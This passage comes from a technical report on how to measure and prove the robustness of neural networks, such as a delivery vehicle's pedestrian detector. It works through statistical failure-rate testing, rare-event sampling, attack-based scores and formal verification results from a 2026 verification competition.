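In the last row, the detector never misses the same person in both conditions, which is unlikely in practice. The formula for independent sets therefore usually gives too wide an interval for matched pairs, and it can hide a real drop. If the detector found 1,920 people in rain, the drop would be 1.0 point, and the formula for independent sets would give an interval from −0.1 to 2.1, which includes zero, so rain might have no effect. If the 20 lost people were the only changes, the correct interval would be 0.6 to 1.4. An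 assessor needs the result for every pair to calculate the correct interval.

Both formulas also assume that the results are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another. But a camera that takes ten pictures per second can collect 2,000 pictures of very few people. Suppose each set shows only 200 people, ten times each, and the detector gets either all ten pictures of a person right or all ten wrong. Then each set has only 200 independent results, and the interval for separate sets runs from −1.1 to 7.1 points.

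When performance is high, a drop that looks small can mean a large proportional rise in errors. If the detection rate falls from 97 to 94 percent, the number of missed pedestrians doubles, from 60 to 120. A fall from 60 to 57 percent is also three points, but it raises the number of missed pedestrians by only 7.5 percent.

Researchers who compare many networks sometimes divide the drop by that of a reference network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* uses an old image classifier called AlexNet as the reference and adds up the results at five severity levels:

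relative corruption error = Σ (E_s − E_clean) ÷ Σ (A_s − A_clean).

Here E_s is the tested network's error rate at severity s, A_s is AlexNet's, and "clean" refers to unaltered pictures. If the tested network's error rate rises by 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 points at the five levels, the numerator is 20. The score is then 0.5 against a reference network whose increases add up to 40 points, and 1.25 against a more robust one whose increases add up to 16. The score is useful for ranking networks on a public leaderboard, but a buyer can't use it to work out how many more pedestrians a detector will miss.

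For networks that output a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, performance is usually measured by average error. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper limit on the mean squared error for a given amount of noise. A tester can calculate this measure without access to the network's internals.

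### Share of failed test cases

A performance drop is the difference between two averages, while a failure rate is the share of individual cases that break a stated rule. ISO/IEC recommends defining such tests when testers understand a change well enough to model it, as with typing errors or simulated rain.

The scoring rule and the cases it counts must be clear, because one set of results can produce several rates. Suppose the detector finds the person in 1,940 of the makers' 2,000 pictures. When the makers add rain, it misses 70 of those people and finds 10 it had missed before. Its performance drops by 3.0 points. Its answer changes in 80 of 2,000 cases, or 4.0 percent. It loses 70 of the 1,940 people it originally found, or 3.6 percent. All three figures are correct, so a supplier who reports "3 percent" should say which one it is.

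The difference can be much larger. If a detector misses 100 people it detected before and detects 100 others it missed before, its performance does not drop, although its answer changes in 10 percent of cases.

In *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 image classifiers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) count only pictures that a network classified correctly before they were altered. They argue that a network that keeps a wrong answer is merely "robustly wrong". Their rule suits the pedestrian detector if its makers also report its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

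### Distance to the nearest failure, and curvature

A tester can also estimate pointwise robustness, the distance from an input to the nearest change that alters the network's answer. Let m be the lead of the top answer, meaning its score minus the score of the runner-up. If the lead can shrink by at most L for each unit of distance, no change smaller than

m ÷ L

can alter the answer. With a lead of 4 and a steepest slope of 2, the safe distance is 2.

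Nobody knows the steepest slope of a large network exactly, so the method that ISO/IEC cites estimates it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. The tester measures the slope at many points near the input and estimates how steep it might be between them.

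The estimated slope can be much too low. If the true steepest slope is 5, the formula guarantees a distance of only 0.8, not 2. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) criticises an earlier estimate of this kind because it was often larger than the distance at which researchers had already found a failure. The makers can use the same check. If an attack succeeds at distance 1.5, an estimated safe distance of 2 is wrong.

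Even a correct distance to the nearest failure doesn't show how common failures are. Two pictures can both be at distance 2 from their nearest failure, even if one has a single failure nearby and the other has thousands.

Curvature is a less direct measure. In arguing for it, ISO/IEC assumes that realistic inputs form a fairly smooth surface within the enormous set of possible inputs. For example, pictures of a street at dusk change gradually as the light fades. If the network's outputs also form a simple surface with little bending, changes in the input should affect them less. The method ISO/IEC cites examines the surfaces of both the training data and the outputs, so an outside assessor may need data that a supplier prefers to keep secret.

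A simplified version in one direction shows why low curvature can't prove robustness. If f is the network's output and h a small change, the amount of bending is roughly

f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h).

Suppose a network estimates a pedestrian's distance as 19.8, 20.0 and 20.2 metres when a picture is slightly darker, unchanged and slightly brighter. The bending is 20.2 − 40.0 + 19.8 = 0. A second network estimates 10, 20 and 30 metres for the same three pictures. Its bending is also 0, but it is dangerously sensitive to brightness.

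### How many trials a rare failure needs

The probability of failure is easier to interpret. It is the chance that a system breaks a stated rule on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. ISO/IEC calls the pass mark for this score a "critical probability".

The obvious method is to run many random trials and count the failures. Suppose the makers want to claim that the vehicle fails to stop for a pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of n independent approaches without a failure would be

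(1 − 0.0001)^n.

To make the claim with 95 percent confidence, the makers need this probability to be at most 5 percent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8.

They therefore need 29,956 approaches without a single failure. At one minute each, these would take about 500 hours. The number is roughly three divided by the failure rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Independent trials without a failure |
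|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 approaches to support the same claim. The shorter test of 29,956 approaches allows no failures, so a vehicle with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26 percent chance of failing it.

Shorter tests tend to make a system look more reliable than it is. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the makers would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 trials. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) warns that rare failures lead testers to underestimate the failure rate, and that the error is extremely hard to detect. For automated vehicles, it proposes importance sampling, in which the tester chooses dangerous situations more often than they occur, then gives those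 results less weight to correct for this. The method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain random testing.

### Rare-event sampling

Webb and colleagues adapted another technique, multi-level splitting, which divides the search for a rare failure into several easier searches. It requires a number s(x) that measures how close an input x is to failure. For a classifier, s(x) can be the highest score among the other answers minus the score of the original answer. An input counts as a failure when s(x) reaches 0, because the original answer no longer leads.

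The method works as follows:

1. The program makes a large number of random versions of a picture, such as 10,000, and calculates s for each.
2. It keeps the tenth that came closest to failure and discards the rest.
3. It copies the remaining versions until it has 10,000 again. It then changes each copy in many small random steps and rejects any step that would take the copy further from failure than the current limit.
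4. It repeats the selection and copying until at least a tenth of the versions fail.
5. It multiplies the shares from all rounds.

If six rounds each keep one tenth and 30 percent of the versions fail in the seventh, the probability of failure is

0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 0.0000003.

With plain sampling, a tester would need more than three million trials on average to see one such failure. The program would never finish if no failure existed, so the user sets a minimum probability below which it stops and reports zero.

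Webb and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties for it, and mathematical proof had shown that the network could violate 172 of them. Plain sampling with ten billion samples found no violation for eight of the 172, while splitting found violations for all 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation for the other 328 properties.

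In another experiment, they measured the robustness of a handwritten-digit classifier while training it to withstand small changes to its input. The training made it more robust to changes of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds. Testing only one size of change would have missed one of these results.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a pass-or-fail test. The user sets a critical probability of failure and an acceptable risk of passing a network that exceeds it. The program needs only a few versions of the picture, often just two. In each round, it discards the version furthest from failure and replaces it with a changed copy of another. If all the versions fail before a set number of rounds is complete, the network doesn't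 pass.

With two versions and a 1 percent risk, the test needs at most 64 rounds for a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and 167 rounds for 10⁻³⁰. At 40 random steps per round, 64 rounds take about 2,560 runs of the network, compared with about 46 billion for plain sampling. *SCARCE* (2026) states that, in general, the computation needed to test for a failure probability p grows with log(1/p) for splitting and with 1/p for plain sampling.

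Tit and colleagues compared their test with mathematical proof on 225 combinations of network and property from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The two methods agreed in 210 cases, and the proof software gave no answer in six. In the remaining nine, the test passed networks that did not have the required property, even though the critical probability was 10⁻⁵⁰. The researchers attribute these errors to the critical probability still being too high. Too few random steps may also have caused them, because the limit on the risk holds exactly only if the program takes enough steps to make each copy independent of the others.

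The search can also miss a whole type of failure. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, point out that the samples can become trapped in one region, which leads to a wrong probability. Suppose the detector fails both in deep shadow and in strong glare. If all the versions kept after the second round are dark, the program may never find the failures in glare. To address this, Kanjilal and Bect keep samples in several directions in every round. The makers could also repeat the estimate from different starting points and with more random steps, and check whether it changes.

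*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses deliberate attacks to find dangerous regions, then concentrates the sampling there. This is more efficient, but it depends on the quality of the attack, and the method can't handle inputs as large as ordinary photographs. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) warns that approximate methods may overlook critical failures and overrate a network. It proposes combining the estimate with a hypothesis test, as Tit and colleagues had done.

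### The assumed noise and the choice of pictures

A program can calculate a failure probability of 10⁻³⁰ only because its user has specified exactly how the noise behaves. Nobody knows the noise of a real camera in rain that precisely. Such small probabilities are useful for comparing a test with a proof, but they do not predict how often a vehicle will fail.

The score depends even on how the random noise is distributed. Zhang and colleagues tested one ordinary image classifier with three common types of noise at the same nominal strength. It kept its correct answers in 62 percent of cases under uniform noise, which makes all changes within the limit equally likely, but in only 44 percent under Gaussian noise and 43 percent under Laplace noise.

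One response is to search a set of plausible noise distributions for the one under which the network performs worst, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. The resulting score is never higher than the usual score for any distribution in that set, and never lower than a score that assumes the worst possible change. The makers still have to decide which distributions are plausible. If they allow every distribution, the set includes one that always produces the most harmful change, and the score equals the worst-case score.

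Most of these methods estimate the probability of failure around one picture at a time, so the makers also need to combine the results for many pictures. An average can hide a few pictures on which failure is likely. If the probability is one in a million for 1,999 pictures and 20 percent for one other, the average is about 1 in 10,000. In Zhang and colleagues' test with weaker uniform noise, the ordinary classifier kept its correct answer 97.6 percent of the time on average. But for about 10 percent of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, the chance of an error was more than 1 percent. The makers should report both the average and the share of pictures with a chance of error above a stated level, and examine the pictures where failure is most likely.

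The last step, from pictures to the vehicle, has no settled method. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) notes that engineers measure the reliability of some systems in failures per hour and of others in failures per demand. For the delivery vehicle, each pedestrian in its path could count as a demand to stop. Zhao considers it an open question how to derive such a rate rigorously from a network's failure probabilities.

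### Hostile inputs

All the probabilities above assume that changes occur by chance, but an attacker's changes are deliberate. ISO/IEC suggests a simple score for attacks. The tester sets a maximum size for the change, runs a program that searches for a harmful change within that limit, and calculates the share of inputs that the network then misclassifies.

This score depends on the quality of the search. Tit and colleagues stress that an unsuccessful search proves nothing about the network's robustness, although a successful one proves that the network can fail. Many attack programs change the input in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. The program may stop too early or get stuck where no small step increases the error, even though a nearby input would produce a much larger one. The true failure rate is therefore at least as high as the measured one.

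Zhang and colleagues tested networks of the same design that they had trained in different ways to classify small pictures into ten categories. The figures show the percentage of correct answers:

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Random noise | 10-step attack | 20-step attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Emphasis on the worst random changes | 89.91 | 98.67 | 41.79 | 33.45 | 0.00 |
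| Training on attacks | 83.83 | 99.63 | 50.86 | 49.46 | 49.18 |

The noise column includes only pictures that the network classified correctly without noise, so its figures can be higher than those for unaltered pictures. The attack columns include all pictures.

The network in the second row seems to withstand attacks on 42 percent of the pictures if the tester uses only the shortest attack, but the stronger attack reduces this to zero. Ten more steps had already lowered the figure from 41.79 to 33.45 percent, which showed that the first search had stopped too early. The extra steps made little difference for the network trained on attacks.

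The first row also shows that testing with random noise reveals little about attacks. Harmful changes were so rare that the ordinary network usually still answered correctly under noise, but the attacks found a harmful change for almost every picture. Training on attacks made the network more robust to both noise and attacks, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11 points.

The draft names several attack methods but sets no minimum strength for them, so a supplier who wants a good score has a reason to choose a weak attack. An assessor should ask for several different attacks, count an input as failed if any of them succeeds, and increase the number of attack steps until the score stops falling. The report should state the maximum change to the input, the attacks and the number of steps, because the score means little without them.

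### Confidence as a score

Under the heading of statistical reliability, ISO/IEC also suggests measuring a network's uncertainty. One measure is Shannon entropy, which the tester calculates from the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the network assigns to the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ.

If a detector assigns a probability of 50 percent to each of "pedestrian" and "nobody", the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two answers. If it assigns 99 percent to one of them, the entropy is 0.08 bits. According to the draft, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness.

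That suggestion is unsafe because the formula doesn't use the correct answer. A detector that reports "nobody" with 99 percent confidence for every rainy picture has an entropy of 0.08 and misses every pedestrian. Confident errors also happen in practice. Li and colleagues' detector labelled a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999.

A developer can also lower the entropy without changing any answers. Networks usually calculate probabilities from raw scores. If the scores are 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "nobody", the standard formula gives probabilities of 88 and 12 percent and an entropy of 0.53. Multiplying all raw scores by three raises the higher probability to 99.8 percent and reduces the entropy to 0.025. The detector still gives the same answer to every picture, so its robustness is unchanged.

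Monte Carlo dropout, the draft's other measure of uncertainty, has a similar weakness. The tester runs the same input through the network many times and switches off a different random selection of its units each time. If the outputs vary widely, the network is uncertain. But a network can give the same wrong answer every time, and the test changes the network rather than the input. The method is also slow, as ISO/IEC acknowledges. At 50 runs per picture, the network would have to run 500 times per second to keep up with a camera that takes ten pictures per second.

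The draft's decision rule for this family of scores compares the probability of a failure with a critical probability. Neither measure fits this rule, and the draft contains no method for converting an entropy of 0.08 bits into a probability of failure.

Uncertainty can still be a useful warning signal if the makers check it against labelled pictures. They could take the 120 pedestrians that the detector missed in rain and look up the entropy of each picture. If the entropy was high for 90 of them, the vehicle could slow down whenever entropy rises. In cases like the other 30, it would get no warning and would not slow down.

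## Proving robustness mathematically

Random trials can show that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. Formal verification offers more certainty because a mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. But the assessor has to describe that set exactly, and it is often very small.

In Part 2, ISO/IEC describes a three-step procedure. The assessor first writes a model of the network, a precise mathematical description of everything it can do, and then states the requirement mathematically. Finally, a program tries to establish whether the model meets the requirement. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or no answer. For a stability requirement, the assessor must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. A supplier who claims a network is "formally verified" should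 be able to produce all of these.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Imagine a toy detector that receives only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, such as the brightness of two patches of a picture. It calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.2

and reports a pedestrian if y is above 0. The function max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero, is a common building block of real networks. These three lines are the complete model.

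For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 0.5, so the detector reports a pedestrian. The requirement is that y stay above 0 when each input moves by up to e. Even for a small e, there are infinitely many combinations to check, so a program can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. For e = 0.1, it proceeds as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
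2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₁ does too.
3. x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so h₂ does too.
4. y is at least 0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

This proves that the detector reports a pedestrian for every permitted input. The method, interval arithmetic, is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, in which a program replaces exact values with sets that are easier to calculate. The sets may be larger than necessary, but they must include every possible value.

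For e = 0.2, the same steps give a lower limit of 0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The program can't prove that the requirement is met, but it hasn't found a failure either. No permitted input gives a y of −0.1, because the lowest value of h₁ requires a high x₂ and the lowest value of h₂ requires a low x₂. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this conflict because it calculates the two ranges separately.

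| Allowed change e | Lower limit from intervals | True lowest y | Answer from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Proof |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.22 | Proof |
| 0.20 | −0.1 | 0.1 | None, although the detector is stable |
| 0.30 | −0.2 | −0.1 | None, although the detector can fail |

Between e = 0.1 and e = 0.25, the intervals give a lower limit of 0.3 − 2e, while the true lowest value is 0.5 − 2e. Interval arithmetic therefore proves stability only for e below 0.15, although the true limit is 0.25. In the last two rows, the program gives the same inconclusive result for a stable detector and an unstable one, so an assessor should count that result as neither a pass nor a failure.

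### Solvers and tighter bounds

A solver avoids the approximation by splitting the problem into cases. On either side of z = 0, max(0, z) is a straight line, so within each case the whole network reduces to simple linear formulas. For e = 0.2, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is always positive, so only h₁ needs two cases:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2 = 2x₁ − 0.7. Since x₁ is at least 0.4, y is at least 0.1.
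- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. This is greater than 2x₁ − 0.7, so y is again above 0.1.

Both cases satisfy the requirement, which completes the proof. For e = 0.3, the solver would find a counterexample such as x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.3, where y is −0.1. Anyone can check this by running the network on those two inputs.

With enough time and exact arithmetic, a solver of this kind always finds either a proof or a counterexample. But each unit whose sign is uncertain doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most cases without examining them one by one, but no known method is fast for every network. ISO/IEC describes another exact approach for binarized networks, whose values are mostly limited to two options. The assessor translates the network into a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the network's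 valid input-output pairs.

Better bounds can avoid much of this work. Because max(0, z) is never smaller than z, the toy detector satisfies

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2 = 2x₁ − 0.7 ≥ 0.5 − 2e.

This proves stability all the way to the true limit of 0.25. It works because x₂ cancels out, which interval arithmetic can't detect. More generally, max(0, z) is at least a × z for any slope a between 0 and 1. Using this bound for h₁ proves stability for

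e < 0.15 + 0.1a.

A slope of 0 gives the same limit as intervals, and a slope of 1 gives the true limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual contest for verification software. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

In larger networks, even the best slopes may leave a gap. The program then divides the problem into smaller parts and calculates new bounds for each, a method called branch and bound. In the toy network, dividing the range of x₂ into three strips is enough to make interval arithmetic succeed at e = 0.2:

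| Range of x₂ | Lowest h₁ | Lowest h₂ | Lower limit of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.32 to 0.60 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

At e = 0.24, the same approach needs at least eleven strips because the true lowest y is only 0.02. Proofs usually take more computation as the allowed change approaches the point where the network fails, so a program may resolve easy cases in seconds but run out of time on cases near that point.

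### The largest proved region as a score

Assessors can use proofs to score robustness as well as to answer yes-or-no questions. In Part 1, ISO/IEC lists the "maximum stable space" among the goals of formal methods, meaning the largest region around an input in which the network's answer provably stays the same.

A program can find this region by trial. If it proves stability for e = 0.2 and finds a counterexample for e = 0.3, it tries values in between. This works because a proof for 0.2 also covers every smaller change. The result is the largest change for which the program proved stability and the smallest for which it found a counterexample.

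For the toy detector, a program that uses only intervals would prove robustness up to just below 0.15 and, with a good search, find a counterexample at 0.25. Better software would raise the proven limit to just below 0.25. A supplier could therefore improve this score by buying a better verification program, without changing the detector. A buyer comparing two detectors should insist on the same software, time limit and type of change for both.

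The score also depends on the shape of the region, and the 0.25 here is for a region where both inputs may move by the same amount. If x₁ stays at 0.6, x₂ can take any value from 0 to 1 and y never falls below 0.5. A single score doesn't show that this detector is sensitive to x₁ and barely affected by x₂.

A large region also doesn't make a detector useful, since one that reports a pedestrian for every input is stable everywhere.

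Researchers who verify many pictures usually fix the allowed change and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly and provably still does under every allowed change. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. Each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each picture.

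| Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network seems more robust, but the unanswered cases could reverse the order. The true share of robust cases is between 66.04 and 72.62 percent for the standard network and between 60.28 and 74.61 percent for the wide one. The wide network may be less robust or only harder to verify. Its 1,433 unanswered cases alone would take more than 16 days of computing if the program handled them one at a time.

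### Proving that a sequence of decisions is safe

The proofs described so far each cover a single decision. Reachability analysis covers a series of decisions, so it needs a model of the network's surroundings as well as the network itself.

Suppose the delivery vehicle checks the distance to a pedestrian every half second and brakes if its estimate is below 22 metres. The estimate can be wrong by up to 1 metre, and the vehicle covers at most 4.2 metres between checks. It needs 16 metres to stop, including the distance covered while reacting. If the pedestrian is 26 to 27 metres away at the first check, a program can track the whole set of possible distances. For simplicity, it assumes the vehicle always covers the full 4.2 metres. The numbers are illustrative.

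| Check | True distance | Possible estimates | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 to 27 m | 25 to 28 m | Keeps driving |
| Second | 21.8 to 22.8 m | 20.8 to 23.8 m | May or may not brake |
| Third, if it has not braked | 17.6 to 18.6 m | 16.6 to 19.6 m | Always brakes |

In every possible sequence, the vehicle brakes when it is at least 17.6 metres from the pedestrian, so it always stops in time. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 metres, the vehicle might not brake at the third check, because a pedestrian 17.6 metres away could appear to be 22.6 metres away. By the fourth check, the pedestrian could be only 13.4 metres away, which is too close for the vehicle to stop in time.

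ISO/IEC also allows an assessor to run the analysis backwards to find the starting states from which a system meets its requirement. Approximation errors build up, which is the main practical difficulty. If a program overestimates the set of possible distances at one check, it starts the next check with a set that is already too large. After many steps, the set may include a collision that could never happen.

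### Collision avoidance and worn bearings

Much of the early work on verification used ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its original logic, a table of about 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 units in six layers, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs for the possible turn instructions.

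Because these inputs have a physical meaning, engineers could write requirements that cover large regions. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, mentions about 50 safety properties that researchers had verified. One is that the system should not raise an alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

ACAS Xu also shows how quickly the software has improved. The benchmark has 186 combinations of network and property. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original calculations took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. The programs proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

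Even so, the 139 proofs don't show that an aircraft with these networks would avoid every collision. Genin and colleagues say the cumulative effect of many decisions remains a challenge. An instruction to turn left may be acceptable now and an instruction to turn right a moment later, but an aircraft that alternates between them could fly straight into the other aircraft.

In the ForMuLA study (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, examined a product with lower stakes, a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. EASA and Collins used formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, to check the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. EASA concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its certification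 objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks.

Collins Aerospace has also supplied the competition with three networks that estimate the remaining life of equipment, so outsiders can see what such proofs involve. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and receive 400 to 800 sensor values. The company requires three types of property:

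- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 percent.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when the inputs do. For example, more signs of damage should not lead to a longer predicted life.
- "If-then" rules: inputs within certain ranges lead to an estimate within an expected range.

Seven programs settled all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. This case suits formal methods because the networks are small and engineers know what the inputs mean.

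### How large a network can be

The 2026 competition included 13 programs and 3,373 questions in its main part. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, on a rented computer with a single graphics processor. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Task | Parameters | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
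| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small pictures in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Small pictures, transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how difficult its questions are. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, with more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Some of its questions allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 colour values. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 questions about them unanswered.

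Most large language models are transformers. ISO/IEC identifies self-attention, which lets each part of the input affect how the network processes the others, as the hardest part of a transformer to verify. Self-attention multiplies values that depend on the same input, and simple methods can calculate bounds for such products that are too wide. If a number lies between −1 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic puts its square between −1 and 1, although a square can't be negative. The competition's proposers had already reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification easier. A modern language model has billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

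The percentages also can't be used to predict how often a proof will succeed on an ordinary product. For the transformers and several other image networks, the proposers removed pictures that a simple method could verify, so that the rest would challenge the software. They also removed most transformer cases with known counterexamples, which is why the table shows none.

The questions most relevant to the delivery vehicle come from a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known family of object detectors. The researchers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and used pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties. The properties required only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identify the same object, so a detector could pass even if it no longer detected any other pedestrian in the picture.

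The indoor task is closer to a physical specification because it limits the camera's movement. But the limits are tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Rough paving would shake the delivery vehicle's camera far more.

### When "proved" does not mean proved

Verification programs contain errors too. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 programs received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate received 955 penalties, largely because of a late fault in the code that writes its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one, on a set of questions where the proposers hid counterexamples to catch such mistakes.

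The competition can check counterexamples by running the network, but it has no such check for proofs. It accepts a claimed proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample. On the transformers, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions and came first, well ahead of α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but ACT received ten penalties elsewhere, and the proposers warn that this set is poorly suited to detecting false proofs because it contains so few counterexamples.

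Some programs don't try to prove everything they report as verified. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports "verified" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that they can be wrong. It still received credit for 115 verified properties on ACAS Xu. Another program, NNV, includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor who receives a certificate should therefore ask which software produced it and how the software reached its result.

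A better solution is for the program to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. It would also help with software written by AI, because a buyer wouldn't have to trust either the programmers or the AI. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second in 2026 and received no penalties in the main part.

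### What a correct proof leaves out

A correct proof shows only that a system meets the requirement as written, so a stronger solver can't correct a flawed requirement. Tramèr and colleagues studied a digit classifier that provably gave the same answer even after an image was changed enough for people to read a different digit.

Text has a similar problem. For one set of questions in the competition, researchers rewrote sentences in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and found the smallest box containing the results. α,β-CROWN proved that a small classifier gives the required answer throughout the box in 418 cases, and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and a new way of phrasing the sentence may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that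 produces the numbers.

Defenders of formal methods can reply that a badly chosen requirement also makes a test misleading, and that writing the requirement mathematically at least opens it to criticism. The bearing networks show that engineers can write meaningful requirements when they understand the inputs. But they usually can't write them for a camera, and a certificate with the word "proof" on it may discourage a buyer from asking whether the requirement is meaningful.

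A proof also gives no assurance about inputs outside its stated set, such as a picture that the camera takes tomorrow. Clavière of Collins Aerospace addresses this objection in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, which presents a method to bound a network's error on unseen inputs with a mathematical guarantee instead of a statistical one. Any such bound needs some description of the correct answers, which is easier to supply for aircraft equipment than for pedestrians.

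The network in the vehicle may also differ from the one in the proof. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Developers often round a network's parameters as well, so that it runs faster on a small chip. Suppose the toy detector's chip stores its parameters in eighths. The constant 0.2 becomes 0.25, and everything else stays the same. For the original detector, a proof at e = 0.24 is correct. But with x₁ = 0.36 and x₂ = 0.20, which are within that limit, the original calculates

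y = 0.16 + 0.06 − 0.20 = 0.02,

while the version on the chip calculates

y = 0.16 + 0.06 − 0.25 = −0.03

and misses the pedestrian.

The competition deals with much smaller differences of this kind. Its organisers run every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the input is within the stated limits and the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the program gets full points, but its answer doesn't count as evidence against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in a borderline case may still depend on the details of the calculation.

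Engineers can close this gap by verifying the rounded network itself or by using software that accounts for rounding errors, as the PyRAT program does on ordinary processors. They can also prove a stricter requirement. If rounding changes y by at most 0.05, a proof that the original y stays above 0.05 also covers the chip. The toy detector meets this requirement for e below 0.225. Without such a margin, the makers would need a new proof for each chip that calculates differently.

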